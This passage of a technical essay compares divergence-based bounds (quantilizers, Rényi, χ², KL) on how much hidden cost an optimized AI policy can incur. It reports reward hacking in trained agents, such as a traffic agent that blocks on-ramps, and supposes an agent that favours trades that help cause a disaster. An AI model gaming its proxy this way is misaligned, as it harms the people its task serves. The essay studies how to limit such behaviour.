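$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le e^{D_\infty(\pi\|\gamma)}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c],$$

which is the quantilizer's guarantee.

As α falls to 1 with c held fixed, β grows without limit. The factor containing the divergence goes to 1, provided that D_α is finite at some order above 1. The factor containing the cost approaches the largest cost that γ can produce. So the limit is

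$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\max_a c(a).$$

This holds for any policy that only takes actions γ can take, and it contains no divergence term. The trader's bound rises towards 15, the cost of cornering a stock.

The KL bound appears only if g stays fixed while the cost c = e^((α−1)g) changes with the order. Dividing the logarithmic inequality by α−1 gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{(\alpha-1)g}]\le\frac1\alpha\Big(D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)+\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{\alpha g}]\Big).$$

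As α falls to 1, the left side approaches E_π[g] and the right side approaches KL(π‖γ) + log E_γ[e^g]. Setting g to λ times the hidden cost gives the KL bound. In the same limit, e^((α−1)g) approaches 1 for every action.

The rescaling matters because, for a fixed cost, the Rényi bound does not approach the KL bound as the order falls to 1, even though the Rényi divergence approaches KL, its order-1 case. At order 1.1 the trader's bound is 13.1, well above the KL bound of 10.6, and it gets worse as the order gets closer to 1. The order-1.1 bound also uses the eleventh power of the cost, so a single extreme action can dominate it.

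Nor does it help to keep the exponential form and raise the order. If h is the hidden cost and g = λh/α, the exponential form implies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\le\frac{D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)+\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{\lambda h}]}{\lambda}.$$

This is the KL bound with a larger divergence, so it is never tighter. But the exponential form also bounds an exponential moment of h under π, which limits how often the policy incurs very large costs. If a cost has no finite exponential moment, only the power form gives a useful bound on its average.

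### Order 2 and costs of either sign

At order 2, Hölder's inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\gamma)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^2]}.$$

A small change improves it. Since w averages 1 under γ, subtracting the mean from both w and c gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]=\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[(w-1)(c-\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c])\big]\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\gamma)\,\mathrm{Var}_\gamma[c]}.$$

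This centred form is never looser than the uncentred one. For the 0.1-quantilizer it gives 1 + √(5 × 10.5) = 8.25. More importantly, the proof does not depend on the sign of c, so the bound still holds if the proxy understates the value of some actions. Overstatements and understatements can cancel in the average of c, but both add to its variance.

Ohnishi and Honorio list the centred form as the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality and extend it to other orders, with the average of |w−1|^α as the measure of departure from γ. They also prove an additive version, which after rescaling the cost by λ reads

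$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]+\frac{\chi^2(\pi\|\gamma)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{4}\mathrm{Var}_\gamma[c].$$

Choosing the best λ recovers the square root. The additive version gives developers a reason to subtract a multiple of χ² from a score, just as the KL bound does for KL.

For a quantilizer with a clean cutoff, χ² is 1/q − 1, so a 0.1-quantilizer raises the expected cost by at most three standard deviations, and a 0.01-quantilizer by at most about ten. This guarantee is good for frequent, moderate errors but poor for rare catastrophes. If one action in a million costs a million and the rest cost nothing, the mean is 1 but the standard deviation is 1,000. The centred bound for the 0.1-quantilizer is about 3,000, compared with 10 from the 1/q guarantee.

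### The adversary behind each order

Taylor's game had an adversary with a limit on the average cost. For a Rényi divergence of order α, the matching adversary may choose any nonnegative cost with

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^{\beta}]\big)^{1/\beta}\le k.$$

The cost bound limits the damage, and the adversary can reach this limit by making c proportional to w^(α−1), the case in which Hölder's inequality is an equality. The value that a policy can guarantee is therefore exactly

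$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-k\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)\Big).$$

At order 2 the worst-case cost is proportional to the density ratio, and at order 3 it is proportional to the ratio's square. In the KL game it grew only with the logarithm of the ratio, and in Taylor's game it was concentrated entirely on the actions with the largest ratio. The choice of order thus reflects a belief about how strongly hidden costs could concentrate on the actions that a policy favours most.

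If costs can be positive or negative and the designer knows their mean and standard deviation σ, the worst cost is a linear function of w, and the guaranteed value is E_π[U] − E_γ[c] − σ√χ².

The best response to these adversaries has a simple form. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a cap on D_α that is too tight for the policy to take only top-scoring actions, the policy with the highest expected score has

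$$w(a)\propto\big(U(a)-t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where t is a threshold and the subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. The reason is that giving an action slightly more probability adds U(a) to the expected score, while the marginal increase in the divergence is proportional to w^(α−1). At the optimum, these have to balance for every action the policy takes.

At order 2, the density ratio w rises linearly above the threshold. As the order goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, so w approaches a constant above the threshold and the policy approaches a quantilizer. As the order falls to 1, the threshold goes to minus infinity and the power becomes an exponential, which gives the softmax policy. The table compares policies of this form for the stock trader, with t chosen so that each has an expected proxy score of 7.

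| Order | Hold the index | Trade on news | Corner a stock | Largest w | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| ∞ (quantilizer) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At higher orders, the policy reaches the same score by taking the most extreme action less often and the moderately good one more often. This helps here because cornering a stock is the harmful trade. If trading on news had a hidden cost of 4 and the other trades had none, the last column would instead rise from 1.5 for the softmax policy to 3.3 for the quantilizer.

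### Taylor's Rényi objective

Taylor had suggested using the whole family in April 2016. Posting as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor considered an agent that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\tau D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)$$

for some positive multiplier τ. Order 1 gives the softmax policy, proportional to γ·e^(U/τ), and infinite order gives a quantilizer. A commenter, orthonormal, added that order 0 gives essentially a maximizer. The order-0 divergence depends only on which actions the policy might take, so an agent can avoid the penalty entirely by sampling from γ with a tiny probability and otherwise taking the top-scoring action. Orders between 0 and 1 fall between the maximizer and the softmax policy.

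This penalty differs from the one in the adversarial game, which grows exponentially with the divergence. Both increase with D_α, so they select from the same set of policies, but their multipliers aren't interchangeable. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, an infinite-order penalty with multiplier τ gives q = 2τ, whereas Taylor's game gives q = √(2k). A developer therefore can't set τ to an estimate of the average hidden cost and expect the game's guarantee.

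jessicata proposed estimating the penalty from actions sampled from the policy, by averaging w^(α−1) over the sample. At infinite order, the estimate is the logarithm of the largest ratio observed. A sample can easily miss that ratio. If the policy raises an action's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a thousand samples have about a 90% chance of not including it.

The post also describes a problem that no Rényi order solves. Suppose a human and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the system can't use the human's method. If the system learns a model of the human's behaviour by imitation, that model will rarely fill in a grid correctly, and neither will a quantilizer based on it unless q is tiny. At a finite order, the system may find the solution, but only by making some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than they are under the model, so nothing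 ensures that it works as a human would.

### Training agents with a χ² penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan later tried order 2 in practice in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They assume that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward under a base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. Their agents make many decisions in a row, so they compare occupancy measures, which give the share of time an agent spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The inequalities for π and γ apply unchanged to occupancy measures.

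Let Ũ and Ṽ be the proxy and the true reward, each shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under γ. Their main theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde V]\ge\frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde U]-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\gamma)}\Big).$$

The quantity Ũ − rṼ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under γ, so by the centred bound its average under π is at most √((1−r²)χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem, which holds even if the proxy is very wrong in situations that the base policy rarely reaches.

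Even when the correlation is high, the theorem guarantees an improvement only for limited optimization. With evenly spread scores and r = 0.99, it guarantees that a 0.01-quantilizer improves on the base policy by 0.3 standard deviations of true reward. For a 0.005-quantilizer, the bound is negative.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in four simulated environments and one chatbot setting. The traffic agent's proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the agent learned to block motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The glucose agent's proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. In the chatbot setting, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

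| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

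Any penalty was far better than none, but the evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. In the glucose environment, most of the gain came from comparing occupancy measures instead of actions, and switching from KL to χ² added little. For the chatbot, where the two comparisons are equivalent, the advantage of χ² was 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. In the pandemic environment, a KL penalty on situations alone scored −10.24, better than any χ² penalty. The difference between χ² and KL was large only in the tomato-watering grid.

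These results also use the best multiplier for each penalty, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A developer who can't measure it would have to guess the multiplier, so the more useful finding for them is that χ² penalties tended to work over a wider range of multipliers.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

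$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde V]\ge r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde U]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\gamma)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde U]^2}.$$

The true reward Ṽ splits into rŨ and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The subtraction comes from the remainder, which is the only part the adversary controls. If the policy's density ratio rises linearly with the proxy score, the remainder averages to zero under π, so the adversary has no effect. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the policy weights each action by its score, and r = 0.8, then the policy raises the true reward by exactly 0.46 standard deviations, whichever actions the proxy misjudges. The earlier theorem guarantees only 0.29.

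In every environment Liu and colleagues tested, an agent trained on the exact worst case had a higher worst-case reward than one trained by the earlier method. This is unsurprising, since their method optimizes worst-case reward. They also report a higher average reward and less variation over a large range of correlations, which is better evidence that the method would help when a designer's estimate of r is wrong. In a variant of the method, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy is most vulnerable to.

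### χ² for learning from preferences

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the order-2 bound to a different source of error, a reward model fitted to a fixed set of n human comparisons between pairs of responses sampled from γ. The model's average squared error under γ is small and shrinks as n grows. The order-2 bound converts this into a limit on the error under the trained policy, with 1 + χ² as the conversion factor. Here a designer can get the second moment of the error from statistical theory instead of guessing it.

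Their method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a multiple of log w as the reward that a policy implies. χPO replaces log w with w + log w, which changes one line of code. The added w corresponds to a χ² penalty. The derivation requires every probability to be above zero. A χ² penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to zero, but the log w term prevents this.

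Using the mixed penalty instead of KL alone has a large effect on extreme responses. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has multiplier b, the largest density ratio is on the order of 1 + R/b for the mixed penalty but can reach exp(R/b) for KL alone. At R/b = 10, these are about 11 and 22,000.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable multiplier, the trained model's expected reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is 1 + χ² for the comparison policy and n is the number of comparisons in the data. A 0.1-quantilizer has C = 10 and a 0.01-quantilizer has C = 100, so getting the same bound for the 0.01-quantilizer takes about ten times as many comparisons. For DPO, the number of comparisons needed depends instead on the policy that the data cover worst in the class.

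The theorem assumes that the class of models contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, that implied rewards are bounded, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their true rewards. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

The Bradley–Terry assumption matters most for hidden costs. It means that people's choices reflect the true reward plus random noise, so more data always helps. If people consistently approve of a response that does damage they can't see, more comparisons will only reinforce the reward model's mistake. The χ² bound still applies to such a cost, but the cost's second moment under γ no longer shrinks with n, so the designer has to estimate it in some other way.

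Developers can also apply a χ² penalty without training. The algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) draws responses from a reference model and picks one so that w is proportional to the amount by which the score exceeds a threshold. This is the exact order-2 optimum. Developers can then draw more responses without automatically optimizing the score harder.

KL is still the usual penalty in practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that many other penalties have appeared in research papers and then been dropped from the next model in the same line of work. It explains that researchers often add them to stabilize an experiment and can later simplify the setup. KL on actions is also easy to calculate from the probabilities a language model already produces, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate the divergence between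 occupancy measures.

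## What each bound assumes about the unknown cost

The less a divergence restricts the policy, the more a bound has to assume about the hidden cost c.

| Divergence capped | What must be finite under γ | Signs of c allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | Mean | Nonnegative |
| Rényi, of order α above 1 | Moment of order α/(α−1) | Nonnegative |
| χ² | Variance | Either |
| KL | Exponential moment, for some positive λ | Either |
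| Total variation | Range (highest cost minus lowest) | Either |

The max-divergence and Rényi bounds also hold for costs of either sign if we use the mean or moment of |c|, the absolute value of the cost.

The total variation between π and γ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Ohnishi and Honorio include it in their list of inequalities. If the cost is between 0 and 1, moving from γ to π raises the expected cost by at most the total variation. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to √(KL/2), which gives the same bound as the sub-Gaussian argument and is useful only for small divergences. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses total variation to limit the change in a proxy's average error when that error has a known range. A known range is a strong assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier work on robust decision-making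 let the proxy and the true reward differ by at most a constant, and object that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the gap is arbitrarily large in some situations.

A finite cap on any of the four divergences other than total variation rules out actions that γ never takes. The adversary of Liu and colleagues can make the rewards of those actions arbitrarily bad. A total variation cap of 0.01 lets the policy take such actions up to 1% of the time, and only the range of c limits the harm.

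The reversed divergence KL(γ‖π) has the same weakness. A policy that follows γ 99% of the time and otherwise takes actions γ never takes has a reversed KL of only 0.01, while KL(π‖γ) is infinite. So Ohnishi and Honorio's inequality for the reversed divergence requires an upper bound on the cost.

The cap also has to apply to behaviour. *Optimizing the Score* argues that when developers improve a system by rewriting its instructions, limiting the number of edits is not enough to invoke the bound, because it does not limit how much the outputs change.

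The following three costs show how much the choice of divergence matters. Each example caps the divergence at log 100, and a 0.01-quantilizer satisfies this cap for max-divergence, Rényi divergence of every order, and KL.

### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

Suppose γ leads to a catastrophe with probability ε = 0.000001. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) gives an exact method for finding the highest probability that any distribution within a Rényi or KL cap can assign to such an event. The paper is about the statistics of extremes, which engineers use to estimate, for example, the wind speed a skyscraper will face once in a thousand years.

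The worst policy multiplies the probability of every action that leads to the catastrophe by one constant and the probability of every other action by another. Its catastrophe probability p therefore determines its divergence. For a cap of D on the divergence of order α, the largest p solves

$$\frac{p^\alpha}{\varepsilon^{\alpha-1}}+\frac{(1-p)^\alpha}{(1-\varepsilon)^{\alpha-1}}=e^{(\alpha-1)D},$$

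and for a cap on KL it solves

$$p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}=D.$$

| Divergence capped at log 100 | Largest probability of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 0.0001 |
| Order 3 | 0.0022 |
| Order 2 | 0.010 |
| Order 1.5 | 0.043 |
| KL | 0.38 |

If the catastrophe costs a million and nothing else costs anything, the expected cost under γ is 1. The worst expected cost is then 100 under the max-divergence cap, about 10,000 under the order-2 cap and about 380,000 under the KL cap.

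A developer could try to compensate with a much lower KL cap, but keeping the catastrophe's probability at 0.0001 would require a cap of about 0.00036. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy under that cap can't change the probability of any event by more than 1.3 percentage points relative to γ, so it could hardly improve on γ. A 0.01-quantilizer gives the same protection and can still behave very differently from γ.

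### A cost that hardly varies

If c is close to normal under γ, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the order of the bounds reverses. A proxy that overrates everything by roughly the same amount would have a cost like this.

| Divergence capped at log 100 | Bound from the formula | Expected cost of the worst policy |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 100 | 1.27 |
| Order 2 | 2.0 | 1.28 |
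| KL | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The max-divergence formula multiplies the mean by 100. The χ² formula adds √99 standard deviations to the mean, and the KL formula adds √(2 log 100) ≈ 3.03 standard deviations.

The last column increases down the table because each cap allows every policy that the cap above it allows, and more. The max-divergence cap allows the smallest set of policies, and the worst of them has an expected cost equal to the worst-1% average, 1.27. The formula gives 100 because it uses only the mean of c, which would also be 1 if one action in a hundred cost 100 and the rest cost nothing.

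The χ² formula is also loose for another reason. It is exact only when the density ratio w increases linearly with the cost. With a χ² of 99, a linear w would be negative for the lowest-cost 46% of γ, which is impossible because probabilities can't be negative. The worst possible policy gives those actions zero probability and does less damage than the formula's bound.

Someone who knows that c is close to normal can therefore apply the KL bound to a 0.01-quantilizer and replace 100 with 1.30.

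A real proxy probably has both kinds of error, a small overstatement nearly everywhere and a rare catastrophe. Expected costs add, so a designer can bound each part with a different inequality. Suppose we add a one-in-a-million catastrophe that costs 1,000 to the near-normal cost. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the KL bound limits the expected near-normal cost to 1.30 and the 1/q guarantee limits the expected catastrophic cost to 0.1, for a total of 1.40. Applying the 1/q guarantee to the whole cost would give a bound of 100.1. A policy that meets only the KL cap has the same limit on the near-normal cost, but the catastrophe could add 380 to its expected cost.

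### A power-law cost

Suppose that the cost exceeds t with probability t^(−a) under γ, for every t above 1. A smaller a means a heavier tail. The mean is a/(a−1) if a is above 1 and infinite otherwise, and the moment of order β is finite only if β is less than a. The bound of order α uses the moment of order α/(α−1), so it works when

$$\alpha>\frac{a}{a-1}.$$

The KL bound fails for every a, because an exponential grows faster than any power, so the exponential moment of the cost is always infinite. This is a case of Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy tails. The max-divergence bound works whenever the mean cost is finite.

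| a | Orders that work | Mean under γ | 1/q guarantee at q = 0.01 | Worst-1% average | χ² bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 1.5 | 1.5 | 150 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| 2 | Above 2 | 2 | 200 | 20 | Infinite |
| 1.5 | Above 3 | 3 | 300 | 65 | Infinite |

When a cap of a given order fails to bound expected cost, some policies within the cap have arbitrarily high expected costs, so no proof could give a bound. Blanchet and Murthy show that if the original probability of a value above t falls like t^(−a), the largest probability under any distribution within a cap of order α falls roughly like t^(−a(α−1)/α). Order 2 halves the exponent, and *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) reports the same halving for a χ² cap. An exponent of 3 then drops to 1.5, which still allows a finite mean, but an exponent of 2 drops to 1, which does not.

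The exponent depends on the cap's order, not its size, so lowering an order-2 cap from log 100 to log 2 doesn't make the expected cost finite at a = 2. The designer has to raise the order. A designer who estimates that a is 3 but can't rule out 1.8 needs an order above 2.25.

Under a KL cap, the largest probability that a policy can give to costs above t shrinks only like 1/log t. At a = 3, the base distribution produces a cost above a million with probability 10^(−18). A policy within a KL cap of log 100 can raise this to 12%. The order-2 cap limits it to about 10^(−8), and the max-divergence cap to 10^(−16).

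Learning theorists make a similar choice when they use a predictor's loss on n test cases to bound its true average loss. Most of their bounds use KL and assume an exponential moment. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives an alternative for independent losses with a variance of at most κ, in which χ² replaces KL. For predictors drawn at random from π, with γ fixed before anyone sees the data, the true average loss exceeds the measured one by at most

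$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\gamma))}{n\delta}}$$

except with probability δ. The weaker assumption makes high confidence expensive. With κ = 1, χ² = 99 and n = 10,000, the margin is 0.45 at δ = 5% but 4.5 at δ = 0.05%. When an exponential moment exists, the margin depends on δ only through log(1/δ), so the same increase in confidence costs much less.

### When actions can be better than they look

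The 1/q guarantee requires that c is never negative. If the proxy can also understate an action's value, large gains can offset large harms in the average cost under γ. A policy that drops the beneficial actions and keeps the harmful ones then has an expected cost far above 1/q times that average.

Carey worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when we assume only that the average hidden cost under γ is at most k. The best policy depends on which limits apply to the hidden reward, which is the negative of the hidden cost.

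| Limit on the hidden reward | Same limit on c | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most b | At least −b | Quantilizer | E_π[U] − k/q − b(1−q)/q |
| At least −B | At most B | Maximizer or imitation | The larger of max U − B and E_γ[U] − k |
| None | None | Imitation | E_γ[U] − k |

Suppose the hidden reward is at most b, so no action is better than its score by more than b. Adding b to every hidden cost makes it nonnegative and raises its average to at most k + b. The 1/q guarantee applies to this shifted cost, and subtracting b again gives

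$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

Taylor's theorem is the case b = 0. The extra term grows quickly as q falls. At q = 0.1 and k = 1, the bound is 10 if b is 0 and 55 if b is 5. Some quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but its q may be 1, which is imitation. For the stock trader with k = 1, the 0.3-quantilizer guarantees 3.67 when b is 0, but only 1.8, the same as imitation, when b is 0.8. Fairly little room for understatement is enough to remove the trader's reason to quantilize.

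If costs have a ceiling B but gains have no limit, no quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 has the best guarantee. The adversary can assign the full cost B to every action the quantilizer might take, then restore the average under γ with a large enough gain on an action the quantilizer discards. The maximizer also loses at most B, and it starts from a higher score. With B = 5, the maximizer guarantees the trader's employer 12 − 5 = 7, compared with 2 for the 0.3-quantilizer and 1.8 for imitation. With B = 15, the maximizer guarantees −3 and the quantilizer −8, so imitation is best at 1.8.

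When the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, every policy except imitation can have an arbitrarily high expected cost. Any other policy takes some action a more often than γ does and some action b less often. The adversary can put a cost of x/γ(a) on a and a gain of x/γ(b) on b. These cancel in expectation under γ, but they give the policy a positive expected cost proportional to x, which can be as large as the adversary likes. For the 0.3-quantilizer, a cost of 4x on trading on news and a gain of x/0.7 on the index fund average to zero for the human trader, while the quantilizer's expected cost is 3.33x.

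The trouble in this last case comes from measuring the hidden cost by its signed average. Suppose instead that the average of |c| under γ is at most m. Since |c| is never negative, the max-divergence inequality applies to it, and

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\mathbb{E}_\pi[|c|]\le\frac{m}{q}.$$

In the example of the index fund and news trades, the average size of the cost is 2x, so if that average is at most m, x can't exceed m/2. Taylor's version of the theorem for Goodhart's law makes this assumption about the average.

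The centred χ² bound and the KL bound both cover costs of either sign. In the KL bound's exponential moment, a gain can contribute close to zero but never a negative amount, so it can't cancel the contribution of a harm.

### Butterfly effects

Whether a limit on the average of |c| helps depends on how large that average is. In 2015, Taylor raised the worry that most ordinary actions might turn out to be very good or very bad because of butterfly effects, long chains of consequences that no human foresees. A driver who leaves home a minute later may avoid a fatal accident or cause one. Harms and benefits could balance across a person's whole behaviour, but a quantilizer might keep most of the harms and lose the benefits.

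The 1/q guarantee was uninformative in the earlier example of a source whose decisions gain or lose 1,000 with equal probability. If the proxy doesn't reflect these gains and losses, the χ² bound is uninformative too. For a 0.01-quantilizer, it limits the expected cost to about 9,950, even though no action costs more than 1,000.

Changing the divergence can't fix this. A 0.5-quantilizer might take only the harmful half of the actions, and its divergence from γ is log 2 at every order. Any cap of log 2 or more therefore allows the worst possible outcome. The bounds in the table at the start are useful when serious harm is rare under γ, but here it has probability one half.

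The worst case requires the proxy to rank actions with harmful butterfly effects highest. If the ranking were unrelated to these effects, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost would be zero, the same as for γ. A weak agent that predicts distant consequences no better than people do has no obvious way to select for harmful ones, but a stronger agent might select for them. For example, if it foresees that a distant disaster will raise a stock's price, and it is scored only on profits, it will rank trades that help cause the disaster above similar trades that don't.

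A small limit on |c| is therefore hard to defend for an agent with a broad task and wide influence, and Carey's case with no limits may be the accurate description. A small limit is easier to defend when the task is narrow and the agent's choices have few lasting effects outside it.

### What samples from the base distribution can establish

A designer can sample decisions from the trusted source and have people look for harm. If γ causes a catastrophe with probability r, the chance that n independent decisions are all harmless is (1−r)^n, or about e^(−nr). This is 5% when nr is 3. So after n harmless decisions, the catastrophe rate under γ is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, and the rate for a q-quantilizer is below

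$$\frac{3}{nq}.$$

The same limit on the base rate gives a much weaker bound on the probability of catastrophe when only the policy's order-2 or KL divergence is capped. With each divergence capped at log 100, the largest catastrophe probabilities consistent with the sample are as follows.

| Harmless decisions | Base rate below | 0.01-quantilizer | Order-2 cap | KL cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 17% | 65% |
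| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 1.7% | 42% |

To show that a 0.01-quantilizer causes a catastrophe less than once in 10,000 decisions, reviewers would need a sample of three million harmless decisions. A bank or an airline might have that many in its records. The calculation assumes that future decisions come from the same distribution as the sample and that reviewers can recognize a catastrophe. If the sample is recent, they would miss a harm that takes ten years to appear.

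When the sample does contain some harm, reviewers also learn which actions caused it, so a designer can estimate the average of w·c directly instead of bounding it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses this approach to choose how far an optimized policy may depart from a safe one. The method caps each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the total to one. It starts with a small β and raises it gradually. At each step, it multiplies every observed loss by the density ratio of the action that caused it, which the agent can compute because it knows both policies. It then adds an imaginary observation with the largest possible loss and weight. It stops raising β before the weighted average exceeds the user's chosen tolerance.

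Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one observation were different. The proof assumes that the loss is between 0 and a known maximum, and that there is a safe policy whose expected loss is within the tolerance. The exact weights require too much computation in practice, so their experiments use approximations.

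In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem modelled on biological molecule design. Without the method, more than 80% of the proposals soon violated the problem's constraints. The method limited these violations. It also slightly improved the best designs when the tolerance was loose (above 0.6), probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

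Those violations were common enough to appear in a modest sample. For a rare catastrophe, most of the estimate comes from the imaginary observation. If the largest density ratio is 100 and all n real observations are harmless, the imaginary observation contributes about 100/(n + 100) of the maximum loss. Meeting a tolerance of one in 10,000 therefore takes about a million observations, the same order of magnitude as the three million from the simpler calculation.

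Samples can bound how often an unseen harm occurs but not how severe it is, so certifying even the mean cost from samples requires a ceiling on the cost of a single decision.

Given a ceiling B, the costs that n harmless samples might have missed contribute at most about

- 3B/n to the mean of c,
- 3B²/n to the average of c²,
- 3e^(λB)/n to the exponential moment.

With a million harmless samples and a cost ceiling of 1,000, the mean cost is at most 0.003, the mean squared cost is at most 3, and the exponential moment at λ = 0.1 is at most about 10^38. The resulting upper bounds on the policy's expected cost are 0.3 for a 0.01-quantilizer, about 17 under the order-2 cap, and about 420 under the KL cap.

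Correlations are just as hard to certify. The χ² guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues assumes a known correlation between the proxy and the true reward under γ. They argue that a learned reward that generalizes well to new cases from γ should correlate highly with the true reward. But suppose a proxy with a standard deviation of 1 matches the true reward except on one action, which has a one-in-a-million probability under γ and a hidden cost of 1,000. A sample of 10,000 decisions has a 99% chance of missing that action and showing a perfect correlation, which would mean that the policy needs no penalty. The true correlation is 0.71, because that one action contributes as much to the variance of the true reward as everything else combined.

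Without an upper bound on the cost, no sample can show that an exponential moment is finite, so one has to assume that the tail beyond the largest observed cost continues in some regular way. Engineers do this when they estimate extreme winds from two centuries of records. Blanchet and Murthy quote a warning that such extrapolation rests on "unverifiable assumptions", and in one of their numerical examples the standard method severely underestimates the extreme value it is meant to find. There is less reason to expect regularity in hidden costs than in the weather. The largest winds and the ordinary ones have similar causes, but a proxy's slight optimism about most trades reveals very little about the harm from a trade that crashes the market.

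## How the bounds behave over many decisions

The 1/q guarantee covers a single decision, but an agent that trades stocks or controls traffic makes thousands. To bound the cost of a whole sequence, we can treat the sequence as one large action. Its density ratio is the product of the ratios at each step. (Chance events in the environment have the same probabilities whichever policy is acting, so they cancel.)

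Suppose an agent quantilizes n independent decisions. Each ratio can be as high as 1/q, so the guarantee for the sequence is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le q^{-n}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

With q = 0.1 and ten decisions, the factor is ten billion. To keep the total factor at 10 over 1,000 decisions, the agent would need q ≈ 0.998, so it would discard only the lowest-ranked 0.2% of γ at each decision.

### Quantilizing a pair of games

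Taylor illustrated the problem with two identical games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and γ is uniform. An agent that quantilizes each game separately at q = 12.5% always picks two numbers above 0.875. An agent that quantilizes the pair at 12.5% picks a random pair with a total score of at least 1.5.

Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. Under γ this happens one time in 64. The agent that quantilizes each number separately causes harm every time, so its expected cost is 64 times that of γ. The agent that quantilizes the pair has an expected cost 8 times that of γ, and this ratio cannot exceed 8 for any nonnegative cost function.

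The safer agent also scores lower, averaging 1.67 compared with 1.875. For a fair comparison, we can raise q in the separate games to 35.4%, which makes their combined factor 8 as well. Their average score is then 1.65, slightly below the 1.67 from quantilizing the pair.

The advantage of quantilizing the whole sequence over quantilizing each decision separately grows with the number of decisions. For 100 independent decisions with normally distributed scores and a total factor of 100, quantilizing the whole sequence raises the average score per decision by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for quantilizing each decision separately. The gain per decision from quantilizing the whole sequence still shrinks as the sequence gets longer, falling to 0.027 standard deviations at 10,000 decisions.

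### Costs that add up and costs that depend on a pattern

The factor stays at 1/q if the total cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each decision. The single-decision guarantee then applies to each term:

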